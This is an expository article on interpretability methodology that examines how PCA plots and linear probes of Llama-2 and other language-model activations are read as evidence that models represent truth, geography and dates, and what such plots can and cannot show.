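# Colour-coded PCA plots as evidence that language models represent truth, space, time and number

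## What a coloured projection of activations shows

A large language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and uses the last of them to predict the next piece of text. To find out what information the intermediate lists hold, researchers often run the model on many sentences or names, reduce each list from several thousand numbers to two, and plot each pair as a dot. They colour the dots by a fact they already know about the text, such as whether a sentence is true, where a city is, what year a book came out, or how large a number is. When the colours form a visible pattern, researchers commonly take the plot as a sign that the model represents that fact.

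In two of the best-known examples, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, plotted true and false statements and got separate clusters, and Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, drew a recognisable map of the world from the internal activations of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. The two papers chose their axes differently, though the figures look like the same sort of evidence. Marks and Tegmark used principal component analysis (PCA), which does not use the truth labels, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark fitted their axes to latitude and longitude.

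Both papers belong to a larger body of work on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They argue that the claim that a feature is represented linearly is well defined only for a particular model, a place inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Making a coloured plot requires choosing all four, and different choices can produce a different picture.

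### Collecting the activations

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position has a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. An activation here means the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. In the Llama-2 models, this vector has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the model's size, so each activation is a point in a space of that many dimensions.

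To build a dataset, a researcher picks one layer and one kind of token position, runs $n$ sentences or names through the model separately, and saves one vector from each run. The result is a table with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. Gurnee and Tegmark saved the vector at the last token of each name. Marks and Tegmark used whole statements and saved the vector at the final punctuation mark. When they used the last word instead, PCA sometimes grouped the statements by that word, and those ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

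### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads out most. For a table of activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it goes like this:

1. Centre the data: compute the mean activation $\mu$ and subtract it from every row.
2. Form the covariance matrix, $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^T$. Its diagonal holds the variance of each column, and the other entries record how pairs of columns vary together.
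3. Find the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the directions $u_k$ for which $\Sigma u_k = \lambda_k u_k$, and sort them by their eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, largest first. The variance of the data along $u_k$ is exactly $\lambda_k$. The top direction is the first principal component, PC1. PC2 has the most variance among directions at right angles to PC1.
4. Project: give each row the two coordinates $u_1\cdot(x_i-\mu)$ and $u_2\cdot(x_i-\mu)$, and plot them.
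5. Colour the dots by the label.

The label enters at step 5 and nowhere earlier. If someone deleted all the labels, every dot would stay where it is.

Captions often give the share of variance "explained" by a component. For PC1 this is $\lambda_1$ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, which is the fraction of the total spread around the mean that lies along that direction. This share doesn't measure causal influence, so a direction with 1% of the variance may affect the model's output much more than one with 40%. It also depends on units. *Seven confluence principles*, a paper on chemical data analysis, illustrates that doubling the values in a single column changes the components of a covariance-based PCA. This matters for language models because a few coordinates tend to have far larger variance than the rest, and PC1 can simply track the overall length of the vector. *Falsehood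 and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) includes a quick check for this, which is to correlate PC1 with vector length and then repeat the PCA after scaling every vector to length one.

### Three pictures that look alike

A PCA plot of raw activations, a PCA plot of activations first averaged or subtracted by label, and a projection onto a trained probe can look identical. They differ in how much order the colours could show even if the model did not represent the property.

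In a PCA plot of raw activations, the labels don't affect where the dots fall, so a model with no trace of the property should give a plot with thoroughly mixed colours. The colours can still look ordered if another property correlates with the label in that dataset. A researcher who looks through dozens of layers and several token positions of a small dataset will also occasionally find a neat plot by chance, and PCA itself bends some kinds of smooth data into arches. But clean colours are more surprising in an unsupervised plot than in a supervised one, because nobody fitted the axes to the labels.

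Labels can be used to choose a plot's axes as well as to colour its points. For example, one can average the activations for each decade and run PCA on the averages, or subtract the mean activation of false statements from that of true ones and use the difference as an axis. Marks and Tegmark call a classifier built on this difference a mass-mean probe. Averaging is meant to cancel variation unrelated to the label, but it also concentrates any chance differences between the groups.

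Farnell (2022), in *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis*, simulated 300 independent random variables for three groups that did not differ, then ran PCA on the group means. The groups appeared strongly separated when they were small. Raw PCA on the same data also showed false separation, but less of it. The separation shrank as the groups grew, and Farnell's rule of thumb is to have at least as many samples in each group as there are variables.

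The mean of $m$ pure-noise vectors in $d$ dimensions lies about $\sqrt{d/m}$ noise widths from the true centre, so the means of two such groups lie about $\sqrt{2d/m}$ apart. With 300 dimensions and ten points per group, the gap is 7.7 noise widths. With 5,000 dimensions, roughly the size of a Llama-2 activation, and 1,000 statements per group, it is still 3.2, enough to look like two clusters. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which weakens the illusion. Points left out of the averages would show no gap, so plotting those points guards against it.

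**Trained probes.** A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that someone trains to predict a property from activations, leaving the language model itself unchanged. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression. With $A$ the table of activations and $Y$ the known coordinates, they chose the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2,$$

where the second term, whose strength $\lambda$ sets, keeps the weights small. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so the weights for latitude define one direction and those for longitude another. Plotting activations along these two directions gives a supervised projection. The map from Llama-2 is one, and its axes are the probe's own estimates of latitude and longitude.

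Such a probe has thousands of weights. When it has at least as many weights as training examples, a regression without the penalty term can usually reproduce any labels exactly, including shuffled ones, and a map of the training points could then come out of random numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore plotted only places that they had kept out of training. The usual score on such held-out data is

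$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

with $y_i$ the true value, $\hat y_i$ the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean every time scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that goes negative.

Held-out points test whether the probe has only memorised its training examples, but they do not show where the shape of the map came from. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this problem themselves. If the model had only one yes-or-no feature per country, and no information about where the countries lie, the probe could still learn a latitude and longitude for each country feature from the training labels. It would then place a French town from outside the training set in the middle of France. The plot would be a coarse but recognisable world map, with its geography taken from the labels.

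A high probe score also needs to be compared with a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the usual ones. Researchers can train the same probe on a randomised version of the network, or on static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. They can also train the probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can fit only by memorising, and subtract that score from the score on the real labels. Several of the studies covered in the review found that probes decode a good deal from the features of randomised networks.

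### A worked example

How much a feature spreads the points is different from how easily a probe can detect it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose activations had three dimensions, each encoding one two-valued feature of a statement. Topic (cities or animals) is encoded as +3 or −3 on the first axis, sentence form (with or without a subordinate clause) as +2 or −2 on the second, and truth as +1 or −1 on the third. Both values of each feature are equally common, the features are independent, and every coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

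A feature that is equally often at $+a$ and $-a$ has variance $a^2$, here 9, 4 and 1. The noise adds 0.04 to each.

| Feature | Values | Variance with noise | Share of total | Gap between values, in noise widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | ±3 | 9.04 | 64% | 30 |
| Sentence form | ±2 | 4.04 | 29% | 20 |
| Truth | ±1 | 1.04 | 7% | 10 |

PC1 is topic and PC2 is sentence form, so the plot shows four tight clusters at the corners of a rectangle, each with equal numbers of true and false statements, completely mixed. The third coordinate separates true statements from false ones. Its two values lie ten standard deviations of the noise apart, so a probe that checks its sign errs only when the noise exceeds five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million statements. Anyone who relied on the plot, coloured by truth, would wrongly conclude that the model does not distinguish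 true from false.

The same contrast appears between two quantities that are both called $R^2$. $R^2$ is 1/14.12, about 0.07, when truth is used to predict the activations, and 1/1.04, about 0.96, when the activations are used to predict truth, as a probe does. The percentages in a PCA caption are a poor guide to either. If the same noise were present in 5,000 dimensions instead of three, the total variance would rise to about 214 and topic's share would fall to 4%, but the four clusters would look the same, given enough statements to estimate the axes well.

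A trained network can compute a feature that doesn't show up in a plot of its first two principal components. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on strings of 32 binary inputs to report the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others is odd, which is hard. The network got both right on every held-out example. In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over half of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one about 5%. The plot of PC1 and PC2 had two clusters, split by the easy feature, with no visible sign of the hard one. The easy feature could also be decoded from the network with at least 98% accuracy before any training, which is a good reason to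 take Belinkov's randomised baselines seriously.

The closest parallel in language models comes from Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that the first several principal components of the activations separated entries by type of entity, although a probe could recover location and date from the full activations. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) provide broader but less direct evidence in *Concepts Whisper*. They studied directions for word-level concepts, such as grammatical contrasts and country–language pairs, and found that in 13 of 17 models these lay further towards low-variance directions than random directions did. They warn that PCA can miss such concepts. However, they measured variance in the vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens, whereas a PCA plot uses the variance of the activations. A feature could therefore have low variance by their measure and still dominate a plot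 of well-chosen sentences.

The plot also depends on the choice of sentences. If the example includes only statements on one topic and in one form, the first two coordinates hold only noise, with variance 0.04 each, and truth becomes PC1 with 93% of the variance. The plot then shows two clean clusters, one per colour, even though the model is the same one that produced the mixed plot. The second axis is meaningless because the two noise directions have equal variance, so PCA could arbitrarily return either one or any mixture of them. Marks and Tegmark built their main datasets in a similar way, with little variation in sentence structure or subject within each. This is a sensible design for finding a truth direction, an axis along which true and false statements separate, but it cannot show how prominent that axis is when the model processes ordinary text.

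The third coordinate could instead record how strongly the two nouns in a sentence are associated in ordinary writing (+1 for Paris and France, −1 for Paris and Japan). In a dataset of simple statements about which city is in which country, the sentences with strongly associated nouns are the true ones. Every dot therefore keeps its place and colour, and the plot looks the same whether the model tracks association or truth. Adding more statements of the same kind would not distinguish the two, and neither would a probe, which would score as well on held-out sentences as before. If association matched truth in only 95% of the statements, one dot in twenty would have the wrong colour, and a reader would probably attribute that to gaps in the model's knowledge.

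Marks and Tegmark discuss close association as one thing their plots might reflect. In their city statements, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log-probability that the largest Llama-2 model assigns to the text. Separating truth from association requires sentences in which the two differ, such as "Paris is not in Japan", which is true but pairs two weakly associated names.

### Decodable, represented, used

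The sentence "the model represents X" can make at least three claims of different strength.

The weakest claim is that the activations contain linearly decodable information about X, meaning that a linear probe can recover X from held-out activations. The result depends on how the researcher defines X. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, where probes that labelled the pieces on a board as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that labelled the same pieces as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

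A stronger claim is that X has its own direction, meaning that increasing X shifts the activation the same way whatever else the sentence contains. The model with one feature per country has no such direction for latitude, although a probe can decode latitude from it fairly well. In the three-dimensional example, truth has its own direction by construction. A PCA plot with clean colours is better evidence for a shared direction than a probe score alone, because PCA finds its axes without using the labels, but the plot covers only the sentences used to make it.

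The strongest claim is that the model uses X, so that its output depends on that direction. A plot of stored activations gives no evidence about this. In the worked example, the plot and the probe score would be the same even if no later layer used the third coordinate. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that, in practice, probes recovered a grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb, about equally well whether or not the task a model was trained on required it.

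To show that a model uses the information in an activation, a researcher has to change the activation while the model is running, let the later layers compute from the altered vector, and compare the result with the original output. For a truth direction, the natural intervention is to add the direction to the activation of a false statement and check whether the model then classifies the statement as true.

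Much of the literature uses one name for all of these claims. The survey by Lee and colleagues credits Park and colleagues (2024) with splitting the linear representation hypothesis into a subspace version (pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept differ along a shared direction), a measurement version (a probe can read the concept) and an intervention version (adding a vector changes it). Park and colleagues proved that a suitable choice of geometry unites the three, but their proof covers only a model's final layer. The famous plots come from middle layers (layer 15 in Llama-2-13B for truth, layer 50 in Llama-2-70B for the map), where a result for one version does not by itself establish the others. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "representation" for activity that is both reliably decodable and causally effective, which no scatter plot can show by itself.

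Calling a representation a "world model" is a stronger claim still. Gurnee and Tegmark use the term for a compact, coherent internal model of the process that generated the training data, as opposed to a huge collection of separate correlations. They apply it inconsistently to their own plots. The caption of the map figure refers to "spatial and temporal world models", but in the running text they more cautiously call spatial and temporal representations only "basic ingredients" of a world model, not a dynamic causal one in their own right. They conjecture, but do not claim to have shown, that these ingredients are part of a fuller causal model that Llama-2 uses for prediction.

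## Truth: principal-component plots of true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark wanted to tell from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true, so that a supervisor could spot a false claim even if the model would affirm it when asked. Earlier researchers had trained probes for this purpose, but critics had shown that these could fail on simple negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark suspected that better data would help, so they wrote new sets of short, uncontroversial statements and began by plotting the models' activations for them with PCA. The 2023 version of their paper covers LLaMA-13B and Llama-2-13B, and the 2024 revision covers Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

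### The statements

Each curated dataset repeats one sentence template on one topic.

| Dataset | Example | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Beijing is in China." (true) | One true and one false statement per city |
| Translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." (false) | Half with the right meaning, half with a random one |
| Larger than, smaller than | "Fifty-eight is larger than sixty-one." (false) | Pairs of numbers from 51 to 99, without multiples of ten |
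| Negations | "The city of Paris is not in France." (false) | City and translation statements with "not" added |
| Conjunctions, disjunctions | "It is the case both that ... and that ..." | Two city statements joined by "and" or "or" |

Marks and Tegmark took care to remove cues that would give the answer away. For the cities, they kept places with more than 500,000 inhabitants in widely recognised countries and dropped city-states and ambiguous names, which left 748 cities. Because China has many cities of that size, a sentence ending in "China" would usually have been true if they had drawn the false countries evenly from a list. They therefore drew each false country in proportion to its frequency in the true statements. In the conjunctions, each half is independently true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, so both halves are true about half the time.

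Other researchers still use these sentences. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies how further training changes a model's use of what it represents. It takes 748 matched pairs of true and false statements from each of three sets: the statements about cities, their negations, and a more varied collection of factual claims.

"Truth" here refers only to whether a declarative sentence is true or false. Marks and Tegmark do not address whether an answer to a question is correct or whether a speaker is honest.

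### Choosing the token and the layer

Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, so a ten-token statement produces about 400 activations to choose from. Marks and Tegmark chose by patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and observing how the output changes.

In the 2023 version, the prompt lists several Spanish–English statements, each followed by the label TRUE or FALSE, and ends with an unlabelled statement that "uno" means "floor". A second prompt replaces "floor" with "one", which makes the last statement true. Marks and Tegmark replaced a single activation in the run on the false statement with the corresponding one from the run on the true statement, and let the later layers compute from there. They did this for every layer and position, each time recording the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. If a swap pushes the answer towards TRUE, the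 answer depends on information in that activation.

Three groups of activations had a large effect. One probably encodes the changed word. Another already encodes the answer, since applying the model's output step directly to these activations gives forms of the word "true" as the most likely next tokens. The third is in the middle layers, at the token that ends the statement, and Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that the model computes the truth value there. They plotted the deepest activation in this group, which is at layer 14 of Llama-2-13B in the 2023 version of the paper and layer 15 in the revision.

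This makes it less likely that the clusters come from a lucky choice of layer. But a swap replaces an entire vector, so it can show where information relevant to the answer is without isolating a truth direction within that vector. In the patching experiment, the model also has to label a statement true or false, whereas the plotted activations come from statements alone. The model may well process the two kinds of input differently.

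### Plots of single datasets

In Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, the activations for true and false statements from the curated datasets separate in the first two principal components. Something closely correlated with truth therefore accounts for much of the variation in these activations.

Truth is not always the largest source of variation. In LLaMA-13B, the "larger than" statements form two long clouds side by side, one true and one false. PC1 runs along the clouds and seems to track the absolute difference between the two numbers. Comparisons of nearby numbers sit towards one end of their cloud. Marks and Tegmark were surprised that the gap between true and false is as wide there as at the other end. If the clouds had separated because the model encoded $x-y$ on a continuous scale, the close comparisons would have fallen near the border. The plot therefore suggests a yes-or-no feature,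 though this could equally be "the first number is larger" or "the statement is true", since every statement in this dataset is true exactly when its first number is larger.

The "smaller than" statements in LLaMA-13B separate less clearly in two dimensions than in three, and Marks and Tegmark do not know why. In the plot of conjunctions, one group of points stands apart. It consists of the sentences that name the same country in both halves, and most of them mention China or India because those countries have the most cities in the dataset.

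The separation also depends on the layer. The early layers show no useful structure. True and false statements separate quickly in the early middle layers, though conjunctions of city statements separate about four layers later than single ones. In later layers the separation no longer appears in the top few components, which Marks and Tegmark attribute to a shift toward features that help predict the next token. Someone who plotted only a late layer could therefore miss a feature that dominates the plot a few layers earlier.

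To measure how much the top components leave out, Marks and Tegmark also removed the first few from the activations and trained a linear classifier on the next few. Those components contained almost no information about truth that the classifier could use. For these datasets, the plot therefore captures nearly everything a linear probe could find, partly because the sentences are so uniform. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues studied, by contrast, the harder feature was invisible in the first two components.

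### A statement and its opposite

To distinguish truth from features that merely correlate with it in one dataset, Marks and Tegmark plotted pairs of datasets in which some of those features would have opposite relationships to truth. They paired "larger than" statements with "smaller than" statements, and statements about cities with their negations. They ran PCA once on the combined data. Separate PCAs would not have allowed this comparison, because PCA can return either $u$ or $-u$ for the same component, so either plot could have been mirrored.

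For the number statements, the result depends on model size. In Llama-2-7B, the points cluster by surface features, such as whether the sentence contains the token "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separate in both datasets, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, they separate in the same direction.

The 13B result would follow if the dominant feature were "the first number is larger". That feature matches the truth value of every "larger than" statement and is the opposite of the truth value of every "smaller than" statement. In the 13B plot of "larger than" statements alone, true and false statements form tidy clusters, so a reader who saw only that plot could easily have concluded that the model represents truth.

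The city statements go through a similar sequence within one model, LLaMA-13B. The plot shows no structure at layer 6. At layer 8, true and false statements separate, but in opposite directions for the city statements and their negations. By layer 10 the two directions are at right angles, and in the 2024 revision they align at a further stage.

Marks and Tegmark explain these plots with two features, one that tracks truth in both datasets and another that tracks truth in one dataset and falsehood in the other. For the cities, they suggest that the second feature is "close association" between the names. Beijing and China are closely associated, so this feature would be present in both the true statement "Beijing is in China" and the false statement "Beijing is not in China".

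A short calculation shows how the balance between the two features determines the plot. Let $t$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. After subtracting each dataset's mean, write an activation as

$$x = t\,f + t s\,g + \text{noise},$$

where $f$ is the vector for truth and $g$ the vector for association. With $s=+1$, true and false statements separate along $f+g$. With $s=-1$, they separate along $f-g$. If $f$ and $g$ are at right angles, the angle $\theta$ between these two lines of separation satisfies

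$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|f\|^2-\|g\|^2}{\|f\|^2+\|g\|^2}.$$

| Length of $g$ relative to $f$ | Angle between the lines of separation | Appearance of the joint plot |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as long | 143° | Nearly opposite |
| Equal | 90° | At right angles |
| One third as long | 37° | Nearly aligned |

"Beijing is in China" appears near "Beijing is not in China" when association dominates, and near "Beijing is not in Japan" when truth dominates. If both are strong, the plot has four clusters, one for each combination of truth and negation. If $f$ grew gradually relative to $g$ from layer to layer, the plots would therefore show the whole sequence from opposite to aligned, without either feature changing direction.

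Marks and Tegmark conjecture that models represent more general concepts as they get larger, and perhaps also from layer to layer within one model. A small model would represent surface features of a sentence, a larger one would represent intermediate concepts such as close association, and truth would come last. These concepts may emerge in a similar order during training. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. The network memorised individual associations within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly. This shows that a toy model can learn associations before truth, but not whether the same process produced the plots from Llama.

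The two-feature account can fit every possible result, which weakens it as an explanation of any one plot. If affirmative statements separate along a vector $d_1$ and negated ones along $d_2$, then setting $f=(d_1+d_2)/2$ and $g=(d_1-d_2)/2$ reproduces both exactly, whatever $d_1$ and $d_2$ are. Lines at right angles could come from truth and association in equal strength, or from two unrelated features, one for the truth of affirmative sentences and another for the truth of negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) point out in *Truth is Universal* that Marks and Tegmark had left this unresolved.

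Comparing several topics can help to resolve it, because a general truth direction would be the same for all of them. Bürger and colleagues used six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals, and fitted a close variant of the equation above to activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Their equation has a separate mean for each dataset, one vector that always points from false to true, and one that reverses for negated statements. They also averaged the activations for true and false statements separately within each dataset and ran PCA on the averages. For affirmative statements alone, the first component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements included, the first two components together explained over 60% and closely matched the two fitted vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97.

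If each of the twelve datasets had its own unrelated truth direction of equal strength, two components would explain only about 17% of the variance between the averages. They explain over 60%, which is good evidence that the topics share most of their structure. The agreement between the components and the fitted vectors is weaker evidence, since both calculations used the truth labels. The reversing vector could represent any feature that flips with negation, not necessarily close association, which Marks and Tegmark offer only as an example.

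Size seems to matter less in newer models than the Llama-2 results suggest. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which are roughly the size of the Llama-2 model in which number statements clustered by whether they contained "eighty". The comparison is loose because they used truth labels to find the structure and tested different sentences, but it is evidence against a fixed parameter count at which truth appears. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that true and false statements do not form distinct clusters in three dimensions in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a separation ratio of about 0.5 where distinct clusters would need more than 1. A single axis fitted to true–false pairs still separated them, on facts the model had learned.

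### How the choice of data shapes the picture

Using one template per dataset keeps most other variation out of the plots. For the number statements, Marks and Tegmark also excluded every number below 51, which leaves 45 numbers and 1,980 ordered pairs. A model knows statements such as "three is larger than two" just as well, but including smaller numbers made the size of the numbers dominate the top components. LLaMA-13B represents the difference between one and ten as much larger than the difference between fifty and sixty, so excluding the smaller numbers removes most of this variation.

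Plotting the closing punctuation instead of the last word has a similar effect, since that token is the same in every sentence.

Centring matters most in the joint plots. Marks and Tegmark subtracted the mean of each dataset separately, which removes the constant shift that the word "not" produces. Without this step, the negated statements would sit apart from the affirmative ones, and one component could well reflect mostly that shift. The step uses no truth labels, and because the datasets are balanced it does not favour either class. But it can make a single boundary between true and false look more accurate than it is. After centring, true affirmative and true negated statements can fall on the same side of zero even if the uncentred activations would need a different threshold for each. Marks and Tegmark leave the problem of finding a threshold that works across datasets to others, and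 Bürger and colleagues found that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds.

In Bürger and colleagues' data, such preparation also greatly increases the share of variance that the plotted components explain. The same two components explain over 60% of the variance in the averaged data but only about 10% in the raw activations, even though the raw data consist of simple factual sentences.

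Marks and Tegmark also plotted three uncurated datasets, in which true and false statements are much harder to tell apart. Statements about companies form three clusters, one for each template used to write them. A set of facts adapted from an earlier study of model editing does not split into true and false clusters. Neither does a set of claims that GPT-3 generated and people labelled. These claims are varied and sometimes muddled (one labelled true is "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable"), so Marks and Tegmark found it striking that the plot shows any separation at all.

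The uncurated datasets still contain truth-related variation. When Marks and Tegmark projected them onto the two principal components of the cities data, true and false statements separated. This is more informative than another plot of the cities, because the axes came from different sentences and neither PCA nor the projection used truth labels. But the curated data determined which directions the plot showed, and a reader with only the uncurated sets would not have known to look there.

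Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, found the same contrast in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. True and false city statements began to separate around layer 8, were almost linearly separable by layer 14, and stayed separate through the final layer, 32. The two most varied datasets, the GPT-3 claims and the model-editing facts, showed no visible separation by truth at any layer, although linear probes trained on the curated statements retained some accuracy on them. Long and colleagues attribute the lack of separation to differences in wording and sentence structure, which take up the top components when sentences are longer and more varied.

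Long and colleagues' city plots do not straightforwardly replicate the earlier result, because the clusters could reflect the answer the model was about to give. They told the model to answer "True" or "False" and recorded the activation just before the answer. When they told it to answer incorrectly, its accuracy on affirmative statements fell from about 97% to 10%, but the clusters remained. These clusters could still reflect the answer, because most answers had reversed, and colouring the plot by answer instead of truth would mostly swap the colours. The pending answer may also explain why the separation lasted to the final layer. In LLaMA-13B, which had no question to answer, the separation disappeared from the top components earlier.

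Curation can also hide features that belong to a single topic. Bürger and colleagues removed their two shared truth directions from the activations and found that true and false city statements were still linearly separable. This can be consistent with Marks and Tegmark's finding that little information about truth remains outside the top components, because the top components of the cities data can contain both a general truth feature and one specific to cities, and removing those components removes both. A plot that clearly separates true and false city statements may therefore reflect a mixture of the two features.

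### Truth and its close relatives

Marks and Tegmark claim that language models, "at sufficient scale", linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements. Their evidence is the plots and two sets of experiments, one testing probes on new datasets and the other changing activations while the model runs.

Marks and Tegmark argue that probable text is not the same as true text, and give examples from LLaMA-13B. Given the words "China is not a country in", the model's most likely next word is "Asia", which makes the sentence false. It also assigns a higher probability to "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four". A feature that only measured how likely the text is would misclassify such sentences. When they plotted their datasets on the principal components of a collection of likely and unlikely text, true and false statements separated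 to some extent, but less than on the datasets' own components.

Marks and Tegmark do not claim to have distinguished truth from what people commonly believe, what educated people believe, or what is uncontroversial or easy to verify. Their sentences cannot separate these properties because they concern uncontroversial facts, such as where Beijing is. To distinguish truth from common belief, a dataset would need popular misconceptions and little-known facts that the model nevertheless has right. Such sentences are hard to collect in large numbers from a single template, and when sentences are more varied, truth tends not to appear in the first two components. A test would therefore probably have to compute the components from simpler sentences first and then project the harder ones onto them, as Marks and Tegmark did when they projected their uncurated datasets onto the components of the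 cities dataset.

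## Space and time: maps and timelines drawn with trained probes

The axes of the world map from Llama-2 are directions that Gurnee and Tegmark fitted to latitude and longitude with ridge regression, whereas the plots of true and false statements use PCA. For dates, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a single direction, which gives a timeline. Each dot is a held-out item, coloured by its true continent, US state or date.

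The probe was trained to put Asian places to the right of European ones, so neatly ordered colours are weak evidence here. The distance between each held-out dot and its true position is more informative, as is whether the probe still works on groups of places left out of training.

### Six datasets

Gurnee and Tegmark built three datasets of places and three of dated items.

| Dataset | Entries | Contents | Target |
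|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Populated places, natural features and structures | Latitude, longitude |
| USA | 29,997 | Cities, counties, zip codes, colleges, landmarks | Latitude, longitude |
| New York City | 19,838 | Schools, bridges, places of worship, public housing | Latitude, longitude |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | People who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000 | Year of death |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | Songs, films and books, with their creators | Release date |
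| Headlines | 28,389 | *New York Times* headlines | Publication date |

A model can only locate a town it has information about. Gurnee and Tegmark could not check directly which entries the models knew, so they used popularity as a stand-in. They dropped world places whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, and for historical figures they kept the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. They still suspect that the models did not recognise many of the entries.

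About a quarter of the place names in the world dataset indicate roughly where the place is, because they include a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the last token, where they recorded the activation, would not be the name of a state. But a transformer passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "County" can still contain information about "Iowa". An accurate prediction for such a name may therefore show only that the model had learned where the state is, not where the county is.

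To prevent leaks between training and test data, they put all the buildings of one New York complex, such as a university, in the same part of the split, and did the same with all the works of one artist or author. Otherwise, a probe trained on one Stephen King novel could have used his name to date another.

### Fitting the probes

For activations $A$ and known coordinates or dates $Y$, the ridge problem described earlier has an exact solution:

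$$\hat W = (A^TA + \lambda I)^{-1}A^TY.$$

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a separate probe at every layer. They chose the penalty $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each value of $\lambda$ by how well the probe predicts each training item when fitted to all the others. An activation in Llama-2-70B has 8,192 numbers, so a probe that predicts the two coordinates of a map needs 16,384 weights.

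The next table gives the $R^2$ on held-out items for Llama-2-70B, from a layer about 60% of the way through the model. The third column is for a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. The last column is the linear probe's root-mean-square error as a share of the standard deviation of the true values, which equals $\sqrt{1-R^2}$.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Linear error, as a share of the spread |
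|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 0.926 | 30% |
| USA | 0.864 | 0.869 | 37% |
| New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 80% |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 41% |
| Entertainment | 0.885 | 0.884 | 34% |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 50% |

If the model encoded location nonlinearly, the nonlinear probe should do much better than the linear one. Its score is at most 0.015 higher, and it does worse on three of the six datasets. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as evidence that the representation is linear. The result is good evidence that a linear probe misses little of the encoded information, but it can't show that the model itself has a latitude direction, because a linear probe could also easily read latitude from a set of separate country features.

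Scores rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better on every dataset. All the models scored poorly on the New York dataset, probably because many of the local schools and housing projects it lists appear rarely in the training text.

Even probes with good scores make sizeable errors on individual places. The maps look tidier than these errors would suggest, because a reader sees thousands of dots at once and the errors partly cancel. In the map of the United States, Gurnee and Tegmark also used a larger marker for the median prediction for each state. A median over hundreds of noisy predictions can be close to the right location even when most of the individual predictions aren't.

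They also varied the text before each name. Hinting that the place was in the US or New York made little difference to the scores. Asking the model for the place's latitude and longitude also made little difference, so the probes can recover a location without a prompt that asks for it. Ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by more than they had expected, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less. For headlines, recording the activation at an added full stop gave better dates than recording it at the last word. Closing punctuation also held useful information in the truth experiments.

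### A map made from country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark's worry that a probe could draw the map from country features alone has a simple mathematical form. Give each country $c$ a direction $u_c$, with all these directions at right angles and of length one, and let the activation for a French town contain $u_{\text{France}}$ and no other country direction. A probe could then use the weights

$$w_{\text{lat}} = \sum_c \text{lat}_c\, u_c,$$

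where $\text{lat}_c$ is the average latitude of places in country $c$. Multiplying this by the activation of any French town gives the average latitude of France. The same construction works for longitude and puts every place at the centre of its country.

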